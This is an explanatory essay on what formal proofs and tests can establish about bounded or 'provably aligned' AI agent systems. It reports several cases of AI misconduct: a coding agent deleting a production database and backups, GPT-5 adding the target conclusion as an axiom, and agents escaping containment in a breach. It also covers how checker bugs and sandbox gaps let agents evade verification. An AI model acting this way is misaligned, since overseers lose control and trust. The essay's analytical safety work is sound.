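# "Provably aligned" multi-agent AI: what proofs and tests of bounded behaviour can establish

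## What a claim of bounded behaviour or provable alignment says

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that makes plans and carries them out with tools, for example by writing files, sending messages or spending money. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act, exchange messages or share resources, together with their tools and environment. Some developers and researchers describe such systems as "provably safe", "provably aligned" or "bounded". These terms have fairly exact meanings in mathematics and program verification but much looser ones elsewhere, so it is often unclear what someone is claiming when they apply them to a group of agents. A few definitions and an example will help clarify such claims.

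### A team of purchasing agents

Suppose a small firm uses three agents to buy things for its office. One buys furniture, one buys computer equipment, and one buys everything else. They share a budget of 2,000 euros a month, a ledger that shows how much is left, a list of approved suppliers, and a payment tool that sends out orders. The office manager is their principal, the person on whose behalf they act.

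One month the furniture agent orders a desk for 1,100 euros, and the ledger drops from 2,000 to 900. The other two agents then read the balance of 900 at almost the same moment, and each places an order for 600. The team has spent 2,300 euros. A *trace* is the full record of a run, listing its states (here, the ledger balances), its actions and their effects in order. No agent ordered more than the balance it had read, so the fault is visible only in the trace of the whole system.

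A *specification* is a precise statement of which traces are acceptable. One example is "The orders placed in a calendar month never total more than 2,000 euros", which the trace above fails. "The agents should spend responsibly" is too vague to be a specification, because two people could read the same trace and disagree about whether it passes. A *behavioural bound* is the claim that every trace of the system belongs to a stated acceptable set.

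Theorems are about mathematical objects, so proving the budget rule requires a *formal model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes a common form, the state machine, which consists of a set of states, the states in which a run may begin, a relation that fixes which states can follow which, and a formula for the steps that must eventually happen. For the purchasing team, a state would record the ledger balance, the orders under way and the balance that each agent last read. If the modeller leaves out that last item and treats reading and ordering as one indivisible step, the bad month cannot occur in the model, even though it can still occur in the office.

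Given a model and a specification, a person or an AI system can search for a proof, and a small program called a *proof checker* can then verify each step. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that finding a proof can be very hard, while a complete checker for the proof language MetaMath takes 300 lines of Python. The checker confirms that the theorem follows from the model, but not that the model fits the office.

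An *index* is a single number computed from a system's behaviour, such as the share of orders that go to unapproved suppliers. Drift scores, which track how far agents' behaviour has moved over a long run, are also indices. *Agent Drift* (2026) leaves open whether formal methods could guarantee "bounded drift". An *index bound* is the claim that such a number stays below a limit. If all three orders in the bad month had gone to approved suppliers, the supplier index would have been zero even though the team overspent by 300 euros.

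### The six parts of a claim

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and railways worked out long ago what a claim of safety should contain. The international standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), covers how to describe a property along with its limitations, duration and uncertainty. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes the standard's note that assurance is by definition about a claim. Safety-critical industries often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The standard definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) ties the safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment". For AI systems, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) asks for a defined boundary, environment and specification in each application.

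A complete claim therefore has six parts: the system and its boundary, the environment or adversary it allows for, the property, the strength, the time span and the evidence. The table compares "our agents are provably bounded" with a claim about the purchasing team that includes all six.

| Part | "Our agents are provably bounded" | A complete claim about the purchasing team |
|---|---|---|
| System and boundary | "Our agents", with no word on tools or people | The three agents, the ledger and the payment tool, but not the suppliers or the bank |
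| Environment or adversary | Blank | Suppliers may send any message, including text meant to mislead the agents; nobody outside the team can write to the ledger |
| Property | "Bounded", with no quantity and no limit | Orders placed in a calendar month total at most 2,000 euros |
| Strength | Blank | Always, in every trace |
| Time span | Blank | From the first order until someone changes the payment tool or the ledger |
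| Evidence | "Provably", with no theorem and no model | A machine-checked proof about a published model, and tests that the installed tools match it |

The boundary matters because the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Gopinath notes that a response that does no harm as advice may have real consequences once it directly initiates a payment. Stroud's slides include a case from April 2026, in which the founder of the software firm PocketOS reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and its backups in a single call to an outside service. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken. A claim about the text the model could produce would not have covered the agent's ability to make the call that did the damage.

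*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do, including by hostile users and under conditions absent from the evaluation. A budget limit that holds while every supplier is honest may fail when an invoice contains instructions addressed to the agent that reads it. Showing that the limit holds with honest suppliers is still useful, but a claim of bounded behaviour should make clear whether the limit has also been shown to hold against hostile ones.

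The strength of a claim depends on whether the bound is said to hold always, on average or with a given probability. "Always" means that it holds in every trace that the model and the stated environment permit. "On average" is far weaker. A team that spends 1,000 euros in each of eleven months and 12,000 in the twelfth has a monthly average of about 1,917 euros, well under the limit. "With probability 99 per cent" falls between the two but means little without a time span. If each month independently carries a 1 per cent risk of an overrun, the chance of at least one overrun is about 11 per cent over a year and about 70 per cent over ten years. Gopinath treats universal and probabilistic guarantees as different claims, and requires a probabilistic one to come with a stated probability model and a risk threshold.

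The meaning of "bounded" varies even among people who define it. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on artificial general intelligence, models its term on "bounded rationality" and applies it to an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost all the humans it affects. This definition doesn't require any quantity to stay below a limit, and it allows an occasional act that everyone finds unacceptable. Readers who assume the mathematical sense of "bounded" will take the claim to be much stronger than it is.

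### Three uses of "aligned"

The other key word, "alignment", is less clearly defined. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, notes that the term has many definitions in the AI literature, some of them incompatible. Three uses need to be distinguished in claims about agents.

"Aligned" sometimes means that a system stays within stated limits. Gopinath's "systemic alignment", for example, means keeping a system inside explicitly defined acceptable bounds while its components, users and institutions change. "Aligned" can also mean that a system does what its principals want, which is close to the working definition that *The Singapore Consensus* finds in much current research, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". In its most ambitious sense, which is also the hardest to test, it means that a system has the right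 values. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, and that research therefore concentrates on behaviour.

The purchasing team can satisfy any one of these without the others. If it spends 1,990 euros on approved chairs when the manager needed desks, it has stayed within its limits but has not done what its principal wanted. If the manager wants the cheapest desks regardless of who made them or how, and the team buys them, it has done what its principal wants but may not have acted on good values. A team with excellent values might still overspend, for example because two of its agents read the ledger at the same time.

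Systems engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. A proof that a team of agents never spends more than 2,000 euros is verification. It does not show whether 2,000 euros was the right limit, or whether overspending was the right risk to address.

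The phrase "provably aligned" conflates these uses, partly because of its history. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called early on for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) set out the theorem he hoped for, that the human is provably better off with the robot. The plan was to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove the theorem, and then gradually make the framework more realistic. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, a machine is beneficial in so far as people can expect its actions to further their own aims, so Russell's theorem was to be about what people want.

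Tegmark and Omohundro define a "provably compliant system" as one that provably meets certain formal specifications, meaning limits that somebody has written down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) then named a family of approaches "guaranteed safe". A developer who has proved compliance with a spending rule and advertises "provable alignment" is claiming Russell's conclusion on the basis of a theorem about a written limit.

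### Safety, progress and the two-sided bound

The older source of this vocabulary is the study of programs that run several processes at once, which have much in common with teams of agents. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove that a single program gives a correct result if it stops, and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalised the two ideas. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "the team never spends more than 2,000 euros in a month". A progress property, which Lamport called liveness, states that something good eventually happens, such as "every approved request eventually leads to an order".

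Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite opening and β for any infinite continuation. Then a property P is a safety property if

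σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β,

and a liveness property if

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

A breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A progress property, also called a liveness property, has no such point of breach because the required event might still happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The team orders a desk, and contacts no unapproved supplier before it does" combines a liveness property (the first clause) with a safety property (the second).

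Safety and progress properties need different proofs. A safety proof rests on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A progress proof typically finds some quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of unfilled requests. An auditor can find an overspent budget in a finite log, but cannot conclude from any finite log that an order will never go out. Adding a deadline makes the order requirement a safety property in the technical sense. If an order must go out within thirty days of the request, any failure is on record by day thirty-one.

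All of these are properties of single executions, but a violation rate across a thousand runs is a property of the whole set of runs, so a claim about it must be stated in terms of probability.

If the purchasing team refuses every request, it spends nothing and contacts nobody, so it obeys both the budget rule and the supplier rule. Computer Things, a software newsletter, makes the general claim that a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties. Strictly, that is too broad, because the idle team would miss the thirty-day deadline. But the claim does hold for plain prohibitions, and most lists of limits for agents consist of those.

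Gopinath's remedy is to bound behaviour from both sides. Let L_system be the set of behaviours that the modelled system can produce, L_min the set it must be capable of, and L_max the set it may produce. The full obligation is

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

where ⊆ means "is contained in". For the purchasing team, L_max might hold every trace in which monthly orders total at most 2,000 euros and go only to approved suppliers. L_min might hold the traces in which the manager asks for a desk at 1,100 euros, a supplier has one in stock, and the team orders it. The team that refuses everything satisfies the right-hand containment, because a trace without orders breaks no rule. It fails the left-hand one, because the desk traces are missing from what it can do. The idea has precedents: in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020), obligations set a lower bound on a system's behaviours and prohibitions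 an upper bound, and Gopinath recalls working with a similar pair at Bell Labs.

The lower bound, L_min, must lie inside L_max, or the specification requires something that it also forbids. Even then, it may be impossible to build a system that meets both bounds. The lower bound must also separate the team's own choices from events the team cannot ensure, which is why "a supplier has one in stock" belongs in the description of the desk traces.

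Even a well-made lower bound requires only that the desired traces be possible. A team that unpredictably fills one request in a thousand and refuses the rest could meet it. To rule out such a team, the specification also needs a progress property, with assumptions about suppliers and tools under which the team can deliver.

Gopinath's main result, which derives a guarantee for a whole hierarchy from obligations on its parts, concerns the upper side of the claim. The designer of each application still has to establish the lower side by showing that the system can produce every required trace.

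## What a formal proof establishes and what it assumes

The budget rule applies to every run the purchasing team could have, and the firm can examine only some of them. A proof can cover the rest, but it depends on a formal model, a written definition of the rule and checking software, any of which can be wrong.

### One overspent month against a thousand clean ones

Even if the team stays within 2,000 euros in each of a thousand months simulated by the office manager, it could overspend in the next month if two agents read the ledger at almost the same moment. A single overspent month is enough to refute the rule.

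Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, trace this asymmetry to the logical form of the two claims. Write Viol(P, x, s) for the claim that program P, after running on input x for s steps, has broken the rule. Anyone can settle such a claim by running the program for s steps and looking. "P is unsafe" then means

∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s),

that is, some input and some number of steps produce a violation. Logicians call a statement of this form Σ₁ ("sigma one"). "P is safe" means

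∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

that is, no input and no number of steps produce one. This is a Π₁ ("pi one") statement. A single case, called a witness, is enough to establish a Σ₁ statement. A Π₁ statement has no witness, and a list of passed cases establishes it only if somebody knows that the list is complete.

Real computers have finite memory. A machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle, checking every state it can reach would count as a proof. Kang and Kim grant this, but point out that a real machine has billions of bits, which gives it far too many states for anyone to check.

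A cleverer search does not remove the difficulty either. Kang and Kim consider any computable method of proposing attacks, including a model trained on every exploit ever written, and give it any computable rule for when to stop. They prove that such a search will report "no violation found" for infinitely many programs that are in fact unsafe. A better attacker finds more violations within the same budget, but its failure to find one is still not a proof. (Test results can support claims about how often violations occur, which need statistics.)

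### What undecidability rules out

The result about searches is based on Alan Turing's theorem of 1936, which in its modern form states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. To apply the theorem to safety, Kang and Kim take a program Q that breaks the rule. For any program e, they construct a new program that first simulates e and starts Q only if e halts. The new program breaks the rule exactly when e halts, so a procedure that could always decide whether a program is safe could also always decide whether a program halts, which the theorem rules out. The construction works only if some program can break the rule and the simulation neither breaks the rule nor stops Q from breaking it later. The budget rule meets both conditions, since simulating a program spends no money.

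The undecidability theorem rules out a single procedure that decides safety for every program. A particular program may still have a safety proof. For example, a program with no access to the payment tool never places an order, and the proof takes one line. Undecidability does mean that some safe programs have no proof in a given theory, and that no general rule determines when to stop searching for one. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system that contains agents so that its safety has a proof before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards.

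### An invariant for the shared ledger

The purchasing team's original design is hard to defend because an agent reads the balance at one moment and orders at another. Suppose the firm changes it so that an agent must first reserve money in the ledger, and the payment tool sends out an order only against a reservation. Let s be the total of orders placed so far this month and r the total of all open reservations, both in euros. The proposed invariant is

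s + r ≤ 2,000,

where s is never negative and every open reservation is for a positive amount. At the start of the first month s and r are both zero, so the invariant holds. The table goes through every kind of step the model allows.

| Step | Effect | Why s + r stays at or below 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent asks to reserve a euros | The ledger agrees only if s + r + a ≤ 2,000, and then adds a to r; otherwise nothing changes | The ledger has tested exactly this condition |
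| The payment tool sends an order for c euros against a reservation of a, with c no larger than a | r falls by a and s rises by c | The sum changes by c − a, which is never positive |
| An agent gives up a reservation of a euros | r falls by a | The sum falls |
| A new month begins | s returns to zero and open reservations carry over | The sum falls or stays the same |
| An agent does anything else, such as reading, planning or writing a message | s and r do not change | The sum does not change |

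The invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, so by induction it holds after any number of steps. Since r is never negative, s ≤ s + r ≤ 2,000, so orders never total more than 2,000 euros in any month. In the bad month, with 1,100 euros already spent, the ledger would grant the first request for 600, bringing the total to 1,700, and refuse the second, which would bring it to 2,300.

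The invariant has to be stronger than the rule itself. If the proof used only s ≤ 2,000, it would fail at the ordering step, because a state with 1,500 euros spent and 1,000 reserved satisfies that condition, but the next order can take spending above 2,000. A failed proof can also point to a fault in the design. An attempted proof for the original design fails at the ordering step because the agent relies on a remembered balance of 900 euros, and nothing ensures that the money is still there when it orders.

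The last row of the table places no condition on how the agents think. They may misread a price, believe a fraudulent invoice or conspire with one another, and the proof still holds, whether there are three agents or three hundred. A computer could also check a small version by brute force, since a model with three agents, one open reservation each and amounts in steps of 100 euros has only 10,626 states. But like the team that refuses every request, an agent that reserves the whole 2,000 euros and never orders anything obeys the budget rule, even though it blocks the other agents indefinitely.

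### The checker

Kang and Kim identify four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees anything about a deployed system. The checker must accept only genuine proofs, and the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent. The formal definitions must express what people meant, and the model must include everything the deployed system can do. The proof does not establish these conditions, so they belong to its trusted base.

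The first condition failed in July 2026, when an invalid proof got past the kernel, the core checker of the widely used proof assistant Lean. Kleppmann (2025) had judged this kind of failure "virtually impossible" in *Prediction*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean's chief architect explained the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel did not check certain parameters in the definitions of nested data types, and an ill-formed expression placed there could make it accept a proof of the statement "False", from which every statement follows, including any budget rule.

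The disproof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written second checker, because of an unrelated bug there. A second checker is still worth having, provided that it and the main kernel are both up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took nanoda's failure as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had let through. De Moura's report, published two days later, describes such cases. A follow-up search with one of OpenAI's AI systems found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

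Checking a proof also relies on software outside the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, got Lean to display a nonsensical proof as correct by exploiting an error in how its runtime cuts up text. Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers. Version 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it. The compiler could still introduce errors, so con-leche also has a version in another programming language, Rust. A false proof would probably need a separate flaw in each version to pass both.

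The kernel bugs in de Moura's report could be reached only by bypassing Lean's normal front end. An honest user is unlikely to do that by accident, but an AI system that has learned to produce whatever the checker accepts might well do it. Bugs in the checker are therefore most dangerous when the safety proof was written by the agents it is about, or by systems like them.

### The theory and the definitions

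Consistency is the least worrying of the four conditions. Suppose a theory proves that an unsafe program is safe. Because the program is unsafe, some run of it breaks the rule. That run is a finite computation, so any theory with basic arithmetic can prove that it happens. The theory would then prove the program both safe and unsafe, which makes the theory inconsistent. So a consistent theory with basic arithmetic never proves a false safety statement of this kind. Gödel showed that no such theory can prove its own consistency, but Kang and Kim observe that mathematicians have studied this one assumption for a century and that every proof in the theory shares it.

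Definitions cause more trouble in practice. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 2,000 − 2,300 = 0. A developer who formalises the budget rule as "2,000 minus the amount spent is never below zero" can prove it at once, but the bound is vacuous because it holds however much the team spends, whether 2,300 euros or two million.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a truncated difference, which let the pair 3 and 3 serve for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. In a separate test of 999,998 numbers, 3 + 3 gave the wrong total for all but one. The kernels had worked correctly, because the statement they checked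 was true, even though it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

Language models can produce such mismatches without being asked to. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and then prove them. When a model did both steps in one pass, 87 to 99 per cent of its outputs compiled, and the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. Even when told to prove a specified answer, the models tended to report failure if they could not prove it honestly.

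The results changed when the researchers froze the translation before asking for the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion to be proved. Mechanically comparing the two stages exposes such additions, but errors in the translation are harder to catch. In one single-pass case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model used as a judge did not detect the error. Newer models may do better or worse. For the purchasing team, one extra axiom, such as "no two agents ever use the ledger at the same time", would make the original, faulty design provable.

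Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no general method can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. They place this task above every level of an infinite hierarchy of increasingly hard questions, whose first level consists of Σ₁ and Π₁. They also show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but it doesn't verify the written proof. Like undecidability, the theorem about ambiguity concerns all texts at once, so a careful reader can still compare one formal budget rule with one English sentence.

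That reading is hard to delegate, and people can easily skip it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a proving tool that returns a correct proof of something weaker than its user intended, and traces the failure to the original definition of what the tool should do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) offers similar practical advice: Lean code carries an important signal, but readers should run some tests on AI-generated code before relying on it.

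### From the model to the office

The remaining condition is that the deployed system matches the model. The proof for the purchasing team treats testing the balance and recording the reservation as one indivisible step. If the firm later runs the ledger on two servers that synchronise every few seconds, each server can grant 600 euros against the same balance. The team can then overspend as before, even though the proof is correct.

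Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a correctness proof relates a program to its specification, but does not show that the model of the world behind both is accurate. His example was the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm, because nobody had allowed for radar echoes from the moon.

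Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on software requirements in the 1990s, gave engineers a way to write the missing part down:

S, K ⊢ R.

Here R is the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world. S is the machine's specification, and K is the domain knowledge, which consists of facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from S and K together. For the office, R might be "the firm never owes more than 2,000 euros for a month's orders". The invariant proof supplies S. K has to include "suppliers charge the price on the order" and "orders reach suppliers only through the payment tool". A supplier who adds 80 euros for delivery, or an employee who orders by telephone, can make R false without affecting S.

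No further proof inside the model can show that K is true. Someone has to check it against the actual office, and keep checking as the office changes. Kang and Kim note that many proofs can share the checker, the theory and many definitions, but each deployed system needs its own comparison with the model. They consider this the weak condition in the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, because the agents escaped through a component that could do more than its testers had assumed.

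### What software proofs now cover

Until recently, finding proofs took too much effort for most software to be formally verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years.

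According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted fuzz tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs, written for the proof assistant Rocq, run to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

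EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 entry points, the particular test programs through which inputs reach the libraries. The proofs establish that, for every input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a modelled environment of a RISC-V processor and Linux. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many for testing to cover.

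The theorem does not cover functions that no test program calls, or copies of the library compiled for a different processor. It also does not rule out a wrong answer that causes no crash, unless an assertion in the test would catch it. The programs are single-threaded, so the proofs do not address faults in which two processes interfere with each other, as happened to the purchasing team. The project did include some proofs of correct results, and Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression format, meets its published standard.

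Other work narrows the gap between the formal model and the machine. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running a complete program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that a proof about machine code needs a smaller trusted base than one about source code, because it does not rely on the compiler being free of bugs. These methods can handle ordinary software such as the purchasing team's ledger and payment tool, but not the language models that drive the agents.

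### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using proofs on AI systems is the "guaranteed safe" approach of Dalrymple and colleagues. They argue that an AI system that could do as much damage as an aircraft, a nuclear power plant or a medical device should meet standards at least as strict, and that its developer should have to show that it does. They also argue that tests alone cannot show this. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

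The case for theory draws on figures for bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the forces on them. But bridge engineers rely on estimated loads and safety margins, and do not prove that a bridge will stand. The comparison therefore supports using quantitative models more than it supports proof. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since their "guarantee" may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computation increases.

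In its strictest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. The world model includes everything that the AI system and its surroundings could do that bears on safety.
2. The specification excludes every outcome that people would find unacceptable.
3. The verifier shows that nothing in the world model leads to an outcome that the specification excludes.
4. Therefore the deployed system does not produce an unacceptable outcome.

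The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether anyone can make all three true of the same system.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that relying on a world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. Parts of reality are also unknown. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they would operate, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Critics add that even a perfect theory would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and that nobody sells a self-driving car with a proof that it will not crash.

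Defenders answer that a world model need not be exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. It may also include many things that never would. The invariant proof uses an extremely crude model of this kind, in which agents may request any amount at any time, and the theorem holds because real agents can do no more than that to the ledger. The method fails when the model allows too much. If suppliers in the model may do anything at all, it cannot be used to prove that the desks will arrive or be safe to sit at. Adding possibilities makes premise 1 easier to satisfy and premise 3 harder, and for many questions about people, markets or living cells no one has found a model that satisfies both.

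Defenders of formal proofs would also monitor the deployed system and switch to a simpler, trusted controller if observations departed from the model. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can catch some of the cases in which it is not. One critic argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but this seems to overlook that condition. Monitoring may still catch a failure too late, and it covers only the quantities that someone thought to measure.

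The specification raises a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. The defenders' more practical reply is to specify something narrower, such as that a synthesis machine makes only DNA sequences approved by a biosafety board. Proving this requires no biology, because it is a property of software and hardware. The board must make the biological judgement instead, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved. But the move may still be worthwhile, because the board can examine a finite list and the machine will then keep to it. No comparable list exists for a requirement such as "the agents never manipulate the office manager", so the second premise still cannot be established there.

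The verifier has advanced more than any other part of the proposal since 2024. Hatfield-Dodds objected that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that treating its rounded arithmetic as exact would make any conclusion irrelevant. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree about the networks. They expect provably compliant software to consist mostly of ordinary code, and would require an opaque AI system to supply a proof for each action it recommends, so that a simple checker could accept or reject the proof. The objection therefore defeats claims to have verified the model itself, but does not apply to a proof about a checkpoint that the model's actions must pass. Anthropic and Theorem have since shown that AI can find many proofs about ordinary code. Their specifications came from tests that programmers had already written, so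 the project is weaker evidence that AI can supply the world models and definitions in the first two premises.

A customer who reaches an agent over the internet can check every line of a proof and still not know whether it describes that agent. Defenders propose using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to link the proof to the running system. These could work, but the guarantee would then also depend on trusting the devices and their manufacturers, and on physical inspection.

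Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the idea that verified tools could replace general AI agents, arguing that people will go on using agents because explicitly written software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. This objection is strong against a plan that depends on everyone giving up agents. It is weaker against a limit built into the payment tool, which applies equally to a person, a script or a team of agents, as long as the money cannot leave by any other route.

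## Proving limits on what agents can do

In 2026 several researchers proved theorems about limits like the one in the payment tool, which apply to any agent that has to go through the tool. These are the strongest behavioural bounds now available for AI agents. They require no assumptions about an agent's values, training or reasoning, but they require many about the software around it, especially that the agent cannot bypass the tool.

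### A framework that accepts any model

An agent framework is the ordinary software between a language model and its tools. It identifies the action the model has requested and carries it out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove limits on what this software can do and leave the model out of the proof.

The proof first replaces the model with a source of arbitrary actions. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declares the model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type Action. An Action is a structured request, such as to read the file at a given path. Since the procedure has no body, the verifier must allow for every value of that type. A model that makes things up and a model hijacked by a hostile email both produce sequences of Actions, so a proof about all such sequences covers both. The invariant proof for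 the shared ledger treated the purchasing agents the same way.

In each step, the framework receives an action a, moves from state s to state s′ and emits an event e, which represents an effect on the outside world. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) specifies which steps are acceptable. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a minimalist framework with four kinds of action. Their policy allows it to read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. The model can request anything, but if the policy doesn't allow the request, the framework emits an event with no effect.

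Real code is awkward to reason about directly, so the proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract system, M, is simple enough for a proof that it obeys the policy. The concrete system, I, describes how the framework operates in detail. For the purchasing team, a state of M might hold only the totals spent and reserved, while a state of I would hold the database rows from which those totals come. The concrete system *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

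1. The two starting states correspond.
2. Whenever the two systems are in corresponding states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the resulting states correspond again.
3. If the abstract step satisfies its policy Π_M, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy Π_I.

The soundness theorem is then

(M obeys Π_M for every sequence of actions) and (I refines M) ⇒ I obeys Π_I, whatever the model does.

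The proof is by induction. For any run of the concrete system, the first two conditions guarantee that M has a matching run with exactly the same actions. M obeys Π_M at every step for every sequence of actions, so the matching run does too, and the third condition ensures that the result also holds for I. Dafny checked the argument, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the test programs, and then compiled the verified code into Python.

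### The other ways out

The theorem is about events in the model. Applying it to a deployed system requires an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which is that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, it can send the firm's files to a stranger without contradicting the theorem. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do, but they note that engineers audit sandboxes and do not usually prove them correct. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a claim of isolation failed because it did not cover every path.

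Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models improve, because it depends on whether deterministic code matches a specification. This is true of the theorem, since a better model does not change the code. But a better model is more likely to find a way around the code that the engineers missed, so effect exclusivity needs more careful checking as agents become more capable.

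The guarantee is also weaker when the interface is broader. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the policy has to allow or forbid more or less everything a computer can do, and a proof that the agent used only permitted actions establishes almost nothing. PocketFlow's formal model does not cover processes that run at the same time, so a proof of this kind would cover the purchasing team only if a single verified loop handled all three agents' requests one by one.

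The policy can refer to actions, their arguments, events and states, but not to what a message means. It can therefore limit whom an agent writes to, but it can't require the message to be true. If an agent is allowed to message the office manager, it can falsely say that a supplier has run out of cheap desks without violating the policy. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness, deception and manipulation out of scope for this reason.

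Even within scope, a verified policy may exclude nothing. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs. They normally hid the framework's code during the step that wrote the safety property, so that the property could not simply redescribe the code. They then used three automatic checks to find bad specifications, for example by removing a proof's content and confirming that Dafny now rejected it. For comparison, they repeated the work with the code visible. One of their two test programs, a document-retrieval agent, did things that the safety-property template had no field for, and in this comparison the model left the nearest field unwritten. The safety property therefore applied to a list that was always empty, so it was true whatever the program did. Dafny verified it, and it passed all three checks. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each such list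 can be non-empty.

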